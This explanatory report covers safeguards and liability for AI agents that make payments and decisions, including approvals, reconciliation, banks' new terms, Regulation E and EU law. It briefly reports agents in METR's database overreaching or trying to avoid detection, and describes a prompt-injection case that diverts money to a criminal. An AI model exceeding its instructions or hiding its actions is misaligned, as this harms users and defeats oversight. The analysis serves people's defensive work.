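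But if the 60 include only two of the wrong payments, she finds 1.8 on average, slightly fewer than when she checked everything. Selective approval works only if the firm knows which payments tend to go wrong. It would make sense to require approval for every payment while the agent is new, record the mistakes, and then relax the rule for the kinds of payment the agent has handled reliably. Someone should still check a random sample of the payments that go through automatically, because the agent's mistakes may change when the firm updates the agent's model or takes on new suppliers.

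### What METR's 44 incidents can show

A company deciding how closely to check its agents wants to know how often agents exceed their instructions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps a database of such cases. Mint reported that by May 2026 the database contained 44 incidents in which agents had clearly acted against their users' intent. In some, the agents had overreached or tried to avoid detection.

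Calculating a rate from the 44 incidents requires knowing how many tasks agents carried out. The rate would be one in a million if they carried out 44 million tasks, or one in 10,000 if they carried out 440,000. An estimate also has to allow for incidents that never reached the database. If only one in 100 did, the real number would be 4,400.

A rise in the count wouldn't necessarily mean that agents were getting worse, because people might be using them more or reporting problems more often. The count is also a poor measure of ordinary mistakes. An agent that pays Hill Papers instead of Hill Paper is trying to do what its user wants, so the payment probably wouldn't qualify as an action against the user's intent.

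The database is better evidence of what can go wrong. Even a few confirmed attempts to avoid detection are a good reason to keep the activity log somewhere the agent can't edit it. A company that relies on the agent's own reports might miss the actions it most needs to know about.

### Approval by amount or by consequences

Companies often require approval for payments above a certain amount. The rule is easy to understand, and fixed software can apply it without interpreting anything. It also limits the money that can be lost through a single unapproved payment. But the amount can be a poor guide to the harm, as these mostly invented examples show.

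| Action | Approval needed above $500? | Approval needed based on consequences? |
|---|---|---|
| Paying the usual supplier's $900 electricity bill | Yes | Probably not, because a mistake is easy to correct on the next bill |
| Sending $300 to a new bank account | No | Yes, because the firm may not get it back |
| Accepting $10 for a keyboard and sharing the seller's address | No | Yes, because the buyer will still know the address |
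| Stopping a claimant's $90 weekly benefit | No | Yes, because the claimant may be unable to buy food |

Meta says Muse needs the user's approval for every purchase, while users can give it standing permission for other tasks. Muse would therefore have had to ask Robb before buying a $10 keyboard, but not before selling one and giving out his address. The rule protects users' money better than their privacy or safety.

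An agent can also affect other people without spending anything. EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Repeatedly Put The RealReal Listings Back in a Cart* (2026) describes a test by Mia Sato, a reporter for The Verge. She asked Meta's Muse to put ten new listings from The RealReal, a resale site, into her cart, where each stayed reserved for 20 minutes. Sato never meant to buy anything, but Muse kept putting the listings back in the cart when the time ran out, so other shoppers couldn't buy them for hours.

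A rule applied to each action separately would probably have allowed this too, since a single 20-minute hold harms nobody and expires on its own. To prevent it, the shop or Meta would need to limit how many times an agent can renew a hold.

Requiring approval based on an action's consequences is harder to set up because somebody has to classify the actions, and Waghmare and Sufi's draft ratings of agents' tools needed many changes. The effect on people is even harder to judge, because losing $90 may be a minor annoyance for one person and mean a week without groceries for another. A benefits office could avoid judging each case by requiring approval for anything that reduces or stops someone's income.

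People, rather than the agent, should decide in advance which kinds of action need approval, because an agent that has misunderstood a task is likely to misjudge the consequences too. They should also keep a spending cap to limit the loss if they have classified something wrongly.

### Waiting periods and reconciliation

A waiting period, such as Railway's 48 hours before deleting data, gives people time to cancel an action before it takes effect. A delay is useful only if someone learns about the action in time and can cancel it. The printing firm might hold payments to new bank accounts for 24 hours and use the time to phone the supplier on a number it already has, since without the call a fraudster would still get the money a day later.

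The downside of a delay depends on how urgent the action is. A 24-hour wait before Muse shared Robb's address would have given him time to stop the visit, but a buyer who wanted the keyboard that evening might have bought one from someone else.

Reconciliation means comparing the agent's records with an independent source, such as a bank statement. It can find duplicate payments and payments that the agent reported as complete but the bank rejected. It can't stop the original mistake, so how much it saves depends on how often staff do it. If an agent sends two duplicate payments of €400 each every working day, €800 of errors build up before a daily check, compared with €16,000 before a check every 20 working days.

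Checking an agent's payment records against the bank statement won't reveal every error. If the agent pays Hill Papers instead of Hill Paper, both records show Hill Papers, so they match. Someone has to check the invoice as well. Staff also spend time on harmless differences, such as payments that haven't settled yet.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because its limits didn't stop its software from trading. The software followed fixed rules and didn't use a language model, but it traded faster than staff could respond. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates stock markets, describes what happened in its 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

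Knight had installed new trading code on its eight servers in the days before, but a technician missed one and nobody checked the work. That server still had a function the firm had stopped using years earlier, and the new code reused the setting that had once turned that function on.

The old function split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It was supposed to stop when it had bought or sold enough shares, but Knight had moved the part of the program that counted them. When customers' orders reached the eighth server that morning, the function kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

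Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. The firm hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Clearer alerts would have helped, but Knight was losing an average of more than $10 million a minute. If an employee had taken five minutes to read an alert, find the cause and stop the program, the firm could still have lost about $50 million.

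Knight also had a $2 million position limit on the account that collected the unwanted trades, but the firm hadn't connected that limit to the software that sent orders. The account ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares that Knight had bought and $3.15 billion of shares that it had sold without owning them, which together came to more than 3,000 times the limit. If the software had checked the limit before each order and blocked any order that would exceed it, the trading would have stopped without anyone having to understand the fault.

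Staff trying to fix the problem made it worse. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, and the old function started running on those servers too. An emergency stop should therefore not depend on staff diagnosing the fault correctly. For a payment agent, it should block new payments, cancel pending ones, turn off automatic retries and withdraw the agent's credentials. The firm also needs to test the stop before an emergency, including whether it works when the agent doesn't respond.

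Stopping everything can also cause harm. If the printing firm stops its agent on payday, its workers may go unpaid, so an employee needs a way to pay wages by hand. Some of the agent's payments may already be on their way to the bank, and stopping the agent won't cancel them. The employee has to check for those payments before paying anyone, or some workers could be paid twice.

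## Who bears the loss and how a decision is reversed

When a mistaken payment gets past an organisation's limits and approvals, who has to recover the money or bear the loss depends at least as much on the payment method as on the mistake.

Suppose Nora, who lives in the US, asks a shopping agent to buy a refurbished laptop with at least 16 gigabytes of memory for no more than $600. The agent buys one with 8 gigabytes for $600. The shop described the laptop correctly, delivered it on time and doesn't take returns.

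### The same $600 by card, bank and blockchain

If the payment stands, Nora pays for a laptop she didn't want, whichever payment method the agent used. The method mainly affects her chances of reversing the payment.

| Payment method | Who can reverse the payment | Nora's deadline | Who loses the $600 if she succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | The shop, or the card issuer through a chargeback | 60 days after the first statement showing the charge, though card networks often allow longer | Usually the shop |
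| Transfer from a personal bank account | The shop, or her bank if the transfer was unauthorised or the bank made an error | 60 days after the statement | The shop or the bank |
| Blockchain transfer | Only the shop, by sending the money back | None, because there is no formal procedure | The shop |

With a card, Nora can dispute the charge in writing and withhold the $600 while the issuer investigates. The issuer must finish within two billing cycles, and within 90 days at most. But she will find it hard to argue that the charge was unauthorised. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Goodwin, explains that US credit card rules treat a payment as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority means that the customer made it look as though the agent could act for them. Nora did that when she gave the agent her card,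 so a purchase that broke her instructions may well count as authorised.

Nora's better argument is about the goods, because cardholders can dispute a purchase that they didn't accept or that the shop didn't deliver as agreed. If she refuses the parcel, she can say she never accepted the laptop, and the shop can reply that it sent exactly what her agent ordered. Goodwin expects some customers who simply regret a purchase to claim a delivery problem. When they succeed, the shop bears the loss in practice, and its payment processor may drop the shop if it has too many chargebacks.

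If the agent paid by bank transfer, Nora has no similar argument about the goods. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* lists the errors a bank must correct, including unauthorised and incorrect transfers. If the agent asked for $600 and the bank sent $6,000, the bank must correct the mistake within one business day of establishing it. If the bank sent the $600 the agent requested, it made no error. It can still ask the shop's bank to return the money, but the shop usually has to agree.

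Once a blockchain network has confirmed a transfer, no bank or card company can reverse it. The companies that issue some dollar-backed tokens can freeze them, but they generally do so for thefts and court orders, not for mistaken purchases. Wallet companies don't offer much protection either. According to ConductAtlas' *MetaMask Terms of Use*, which tracks changes to a crypto wallet's terms, users bear full responsibility for an agent they authorise, even for unauthorised transactions, though British and European consumers keep their statutory rights.

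### When a transfer counts as unauthorised

A US customer's strongest protection covers unauthorised transfers from a personal account. CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, part of a rule called Regulation E, defines a transfer as unauthorised only if someone other than the customer started it, that person had no actual authority to do so, and the customer got no benefit from it. Nora's laptop purchase does not qualify because she benefited by receiving the laptop.

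Suppose instead that she gives the agent her bank password to pay an electricity bill, and it sends $600 to a stranger. She gets no benefit and never approved the payment. But the definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the customer gave access, until the customer tells the bank that this person may no longer make them. Under the official commentary, a customer is also "fully liable" if someone they authorised, such as a family member or co-worker, exceeds that authority.

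Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, so it's unclear how the exclusion applies to software. A court could decide that Nora gave her password to an organisation, the company that runs the agent. If she ran the agent on her own computer, her bank could argue that she had started the transfer herself. She would probably have to pay in either case.

A customer whose password is stolen is much better off than one who shares it with an agent. Under the federal rule, *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* (eCFR), Nora would owe at most $50 if she told the bank within two business days of learning about the theft. If she waited, and the thief took $200 during those two days and $400 afterwards, she would owe up to $450, which is $50 for the first two days plus the $400 that an earlier call would have prevented. If she had shared her password with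 an agent and it transferred the same amounts, she could lose the whole $600.

The CFPB also treats a transfer as unauthorised if a hacker steals the customer's details from a company they had shared them with. Prompt injection falls between that case and the shared password. If hidden text on a web page leads the agent to send $600 to a criminal, the criminal has committed fraud but never had the password, which Nora gave to the agent. If Nora reported the fraud, her bank would respond that she had shared her access. Hill (2026) reports in *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* that lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer law and lead to litigation.

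Businesses have less protection. If a bank and a business customer agree on a reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even if nobody at the business authorised it. If the printing firm's agent pays Hill Papers instead of Hill Paper, the firm would have to ask Hill Papers to return the money. The firm is generally legally entitled to recover a mistaken payment, but it may have to sue.

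### What the banks' new terms change

Several US banks rewrote their terms in autumn 2026 to make customers responsible for their agents. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) tells customers that from 24 November the bank may treat requests from an outside AI tool as if they came directly from the customer. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) reports that under the full agreement, which is stricter, the bank treats every transaction an agent starts as authorised and accepts no duty to monitor what agents do.

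The May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) already made customers responsible for transactions by their human delegates, including "those you did not want or intend", unless the law prohibited it.

The most unusual new term, described in Realtid's Swedish news report *Bankerna*, requires customers to withdraw an agent's authority in time, keep evidence that they did so and show it to the bank on request. A spokesperson for the bank said customers can grant and withdraw authority outside its systems, so it can't always see when this happens. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if a customer can prove they told the agent to stop and it carried on anyway.

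Under Regulation E, customers regain their protection by notifying the bank, and a phone call is enough. Instructing only the agent doesn't restore it. The rule doesn't require proof that the agent received the instruction, so for personal accounts Wells Fargo may be asking for more than the law allows.

Citi already bars outside agents. In November it changed its terms so that customers who give one access anyway are responsible for what it does. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that this applies even if someone hacks the agent, but that customers face no extra liability when they use Citi's own AI tools.

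The clause on hacking probably goes too far. US law prohibits agreements that waive a customer's rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the basis for Regulation E. The CFPB's position, as summarized by Orrick (2021), another law firm, is that a bank can't remove those protections just because a customer shared account information with a third party. If a hacker steals Nora's password from her agent's provider and empties her account, Citi's terms shouldn't prevent a refund. But the CFPB's position comes from its compliance guidance, and a court could read the law differently.

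The new terms mostly restate a rule on agents' own mistakes that already favoured banks. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan told investors "There's a liability transfer", according to More in *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable*. That overstates the change for customers who gave an agent their password, who were already liable in most cases. In practice, fewer agents may now be able to get into accounts. The broker Charles Schwab says that 10 to 20 times a week it blocks an agent trying to move a client's money, a small number for a company with millions of customers.

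Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) reports that the retailer Target has changed its terms to treat purchases through AI agents as authorised by the customer.

Regulators have moved more slowly. US officials privately welcomed the banks' restrictions and think the law on customer authorisation and liability may need clarifying, according to The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026). In August, the CFPB sent the White House a revised draft of its rule on sharing bank data, which could determine whether an agent can count as a customer's authorised representative. In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority told businesses in March 2026 that they are as responsible for their AI agents' dealings with consumers as for their employees'. This does not help a consumer whose own agent bought the wrong laptop.

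British and European payment law generally requires a bank to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. If the customer disputes a payment, the bank has to prove that they authorised it. But the law predates AI agents, and whether a payment was authorised depends on whether the customer consented to it, which is hard to establish when they approved a goal instead of a particular payment.

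### American Express's offer to cover agent errors

American Express announced a more generous approach, Agent Purchase Protection, in April 2026. The company's *The next generation of commerce* (2026) describes coverage for US cardholders when an agent's purchase differs from what they had approved. American Express would refund the full price and other reasonable costs that resulted directly from the error.

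Nora can claim only if her agent is registered with American Express and sent the company her authenticated instructions before the dispute. She must also try to return the laptop if the shop allows it. "At least 16 gigabytes" is easy to check, so her claim looks strong. If she had asked for the "best" laptop under $600, the company could reject the claim because nobody can verify what she meant.

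The company wrote these terms in the future tense, with the list of registered agents still to come, and can change the terms at any time. Kiplinger describes American Express as the only card provider currently offering such protection. Before relying on the protection, cardholders should check that it has started and that their agent is registered.

### What a signed mandate can't decide

Under AP2, a signed mandate records the limits a user has approved, which would make Nora's purchase easier to reconstruct. But the agent could leave the memory requirement out of its draft, and Nora could approve the draft without noticing, like the buyer who confirmed trainers in the wrong size.

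If the agent's provider kept Nora's original request, that record proves the agent dropped the requirement. Nora and the provider can still disagree about who should pay. The provider will say she should have read the confirmation screen, and Nora will say she used an agent so she wouldn't have to compare specifications.

Some records can't establish whether the user authorised the purchase. Aashis Luitel, in Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one. The shop has a valid order, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has a valid charge. All three records are accurate, but none links the charge to the task. The shop never saw the new instruction and may have relied on permission the user gave weeks earlier.

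Luitel proposes a signed record that connects the user, the agent and the task, with limits that the shop and the payment service can check before each action. A US Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act, would require some agents to keep real-time records of their actions and would have a government institute identify or develop standards for verifying a user's permission. The bill wouldn't expressly require evidence that links the different companies' systems.

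Instructions can have gaps even when the records are perfect. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight within the user's stated limits but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user never mentioned connection times, but most people would assume that they wanted a journey they could complete. US payment law doesn't specify whether the user or the agent's provider bears the resulting loss, so courts would have to apply general legal principles to the facts of each case.

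Returns policies raise a similar problem. Nora's agent may have clicked "I agree" on the shop's no-returns policy without showing it to her. PYMNTS reports that the law firm Sheppard Mullin suggests merchants could require users to explicitly authorise their agents to accept terms for them. That would give the shop stronger evidence of consent, though Nora would still not have read the policy.

### Who should pay

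*AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (PYMNTS, 2026) explains that US law doesn't recognise software as a legal person, so a court has to attribute the loss from an agent's mistake to somebody else. In *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that a group of researchers see the lack of any duty to repay such losses as the defining weakness of AI agents.

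The case for making users pay is that they chose the agent, benefit from it and know what they want. A user who gets refunds for every disappointing purchase also has little reason to write clear instructions or set a spending limit. But users can't inspect the model or know how often it drops a requirement. Kacy Kim, a marketing professor at Bryant University, points out that consumers approve goals, not every click (Wired, quoted in Realtid).

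The agent's provider can do more to prevent errors. It sees mistakes across all its users, can correct the software and can spread the cost. Suppose one purchase in 200 goes wrong and the average purchase is $200, as it is for Muse. Even if every error wasted the full price, covering the losses would cost an average of $1 per purchase. Providers would have to charge for this coverage or require more approvals, and some would face false claims. A small developer might go bankrupt, and a free program that users run themselves may have no company to pay for losses.

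Shops can't easily prevent this kind of mistake, because they see the order but not the conversation that led to it. They can display important terms where an agent will relay them to the customer, and they can take goods back and resell them. But making shops pay whenever a customer is unhappy would hurt small ones most. Large merchants may be able to pass the cost to the agent's provider by contract, but small ones usually lack the bargaining power.

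Banks can delay or block an unusual payment, and they already have staff who investigate errors. But they can't tell whether a normal-looking $600 payment is for the right laptop, so it is reasonable for them not to insure such purchases. Their warnings about liability also serve their commercial interests, because agents could move customers' idle deposits to accounts that pay more. According to The Paypers, paying 3% on such deposits would cost JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo a combined $47 billion a year.

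The provider has the weakest excuse when an agent breaks a clear, recorded instruction, as Nora's did. If she could resell the laptop for $450, her loss would be $150, and the provider could pay her that amount instead of the whole price. Users have a weaker claim when the instruction was vague. The shop should pay if it described the goods wrongly, and the bank should pay for transfers made after the customer told it to stop the agent. A contract could set out this division in advance. At present, providers can write terms that put nearly all the risk on users, and most users will accept them without reading them.

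### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Nora can say how much she lost and can complain to her bank or card issuer. Someone who loses a shift, a benefit or a place in a queue may not know that software was involved. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, addresses part of this problem by giving people the right not to be subject to a decision that relies solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects.

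The article allows such decisions in three situations: when a contract requires them, when the person has explicitly consented, or when EU or national law authorises them. In the first two, the organisation must let people ask for human review, give their point of view and contest the decision. In the third, which benefits offices usually rely on, the law itself must contain suitable safeguards. Other articles require organisations to tell people about these decisions and give them meaningful information about the logic behind them.

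The word "solely" once made the rule easy to avoid. A credit-scoring company could say it only supplied a number, and the lender could say a person had made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice closed much of this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A lender had refused someone a loan, and SCHUFA would explain their score only in general terms. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

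If a company's reviewers approve whatever the software recommends, its decisions may still legally count as automated. In April 2023, an appeal court in Amsterdam found that human involvement in some of Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts was little more than symbolic.

Article 22 can apply to rankings, but not to all of them. A hospital might say that its software only orders the referral letters and that a doctor decides each patient's treatment. A patient could answer that their place in the queue is itself a decision, since nobody reviews it before it takes effect. This argument seems good if the software adds three weeks to the wait, but poor if it adds ten minutes. The SCHUFA ruling doesn't settle the point because it concerned a refused loan. Similarly, losing one shift on a rota may not be significant enough for Article 22 to apply, but losing most of a month's shifts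 probably is.

Article 22 also does not pause a decision while someone contests it. Organisations generally have a month to respond to a request under the GDPR and can extend that by two months if the request is complex. A claimant whose benefit stopped on the first of the month could miss three rent payments before a response is legally due.

Two lesser-known articles may help more. Article 18 lets people who dispute the accuracy of their data ask an organisation to stop using it while it checks. Article 19 requires an organisation that corrects data to inform everyone it has shared the data with, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Maria Silva, who was unemployed but whose record showed another woman's wages, could use Article 18 to challenge the €900 figure. If the benefits office corrected it, Article 19 would oblige the office to tell the housing office. But Article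 18 has exceptions, such as for important public interests, and freezing the figure wouldn't necessarily restart her payments.

The UK has kept a looser version of these rules. Since February 2026, organisations there have been able to make most significant decisions automatically if they inform people and offer them human review and a way to contest the result. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

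### Work, benefits and emergency calls under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act covers rankings more directly. It classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including these three:

- allocating work based on people's behaviour or personal traits, and decisions about promotion or dismissal
- assessing who is eligible for essential public benefits and services, and granting, reducing, stopping or reclaiming them
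- classifying emergency calls, setting the priority for sending emergency services, and triaging emergency patients

A system that ranks ambulance calls is therefore high-risk even if a person sends every ambulance. A program that gives fewer shifts to workers with poor attendance would probably be high-risk too. The café's program might not be, if its only inputs are who is available and what they cost.

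These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May to delay them until 2 December 2027 for these uses. The new date is 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of a regulated product, including many medical devices that put a radiologist's scans in order. Systems in use before the rules apply are largely exempt until someone changes their design significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030.

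Under the EU AI Act, organisations that use a high-risk system will have to assign competent people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people when it is used to help make decisions about them. Employers must inform workers before using one. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in a decision that significantly affects them, even when a person made the final choice. That right will be hard to use before the high-risk classification takes effect.

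If Luna's shop were in Paris, the dismissed employee might struggle to use Article 22 of the GDPR, because people at Andon Labs had influenced and approved the dismissal. The AI Act's right to an explanation would fit better, since it applies when a person relies on the software's recommendation. The employee might then have learned that the warnings came from a conversation Luna couldn't check.

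The Act neither gives the employee an appeal against the dismissal nor suspends it while they wait for an explanation. They can complain to a regulator, but they would still need employment law to get the job back. For emergency calls, a right that people exercise afterwards doesn't help a patient whose ambulance came too late, so nearly all the protection has to come from testing and oversight beforehand.

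### Two weeks to review a courier's suspension

The EU's Platform Work Directive offers stronger rights to people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law, and what a worker can claim depends on whether their country has done so.

The directive covers the daily allocation of work as well as final decisions. Platforms must tell workers about automated systems that affect their assignments, earnings and working time. Workers can ask a person at the company to explain a decision that software made or supported. Only a person may suspend or close an account or make an equally harmful decision. The company must give written reasons for a suspension by the day it begins.

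If a worker asks for a review, the company must reply within two weeks. That is faster than the GDPR requires, but a suspension can continue in the meantime. A courier who earns €80 a day and works five days a week could lose €800 before getting an answer. If the decision breached the worker's rights, the company must correct it or, if that isn't possible, pay compensation.

The directive applies to digital labour platforms, so someone with an ordinary job in a shop or café generally doesn't have these rights, even if similar software writes the rota.

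### Paying workers when the schedule changes

US predictable-scheduling laws apply to the published schedule whether a manager or a program changed it, which avoids most arguments about what the software decided. Oregon has a statewide law, and cities including New York, Chicago, Seattle and Los Angeles have local ones. There is no general federal law.

Oregon's scheduling law covers retail, hospitality and food service employers with at least 500 employees worldwide. They must publish schedules 14 days ahead, and workers can refuse shifts added later. If an employer cancels a shift with less notice than that, it generally owes the worker half the wages for the lost hours.

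If the café belonged to a chain of that size, it would have to pay the worker $45 for cancelling her six-hour Friday shift at $15 an hour. She had spent $40 on childcare, so she would end the day $5 ahead instead of $40 behind. She would get the money without having to prove that the forecast was wrong or find out how the program had chosen her.

These laws don't guarantee a fair share of shifts. A program could give one worker every quiet Tuesday and another every busy Saturday and still comply, as long as it published the rota on time. A worker usually can't stop a cancellation by complaining, either. The payment reduces the loss only if the employer pays it promptly, and a worker who has to file a complaint to get it may wait months.

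### Keeping benefits going during an appeal

The clearest protection during an appeal comes from *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), in which the US Supreme Court ruled that officials must offer welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their payments. The court reasoned that someone who loses their only income while a dispute continues may have nothing to live on and may struggle to argue their case.

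Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, has a similar rule. If someone asks for a hearing before a cut takes effect, the agency generally has to continue their coverage until it decides the case. The person may have to repay the cost if they lose, which can discourage people with good claims from appealing.

Continued payment during an appeal depends on proper notice. If an agent stops a benefit and the letter goes to an old address, the claimant may miss the appeal deadline and lose the right to continued payment. The rule also can't help someone whose application is still at the bottom of a queue, because they have no payment to continue and no decision to appeal.
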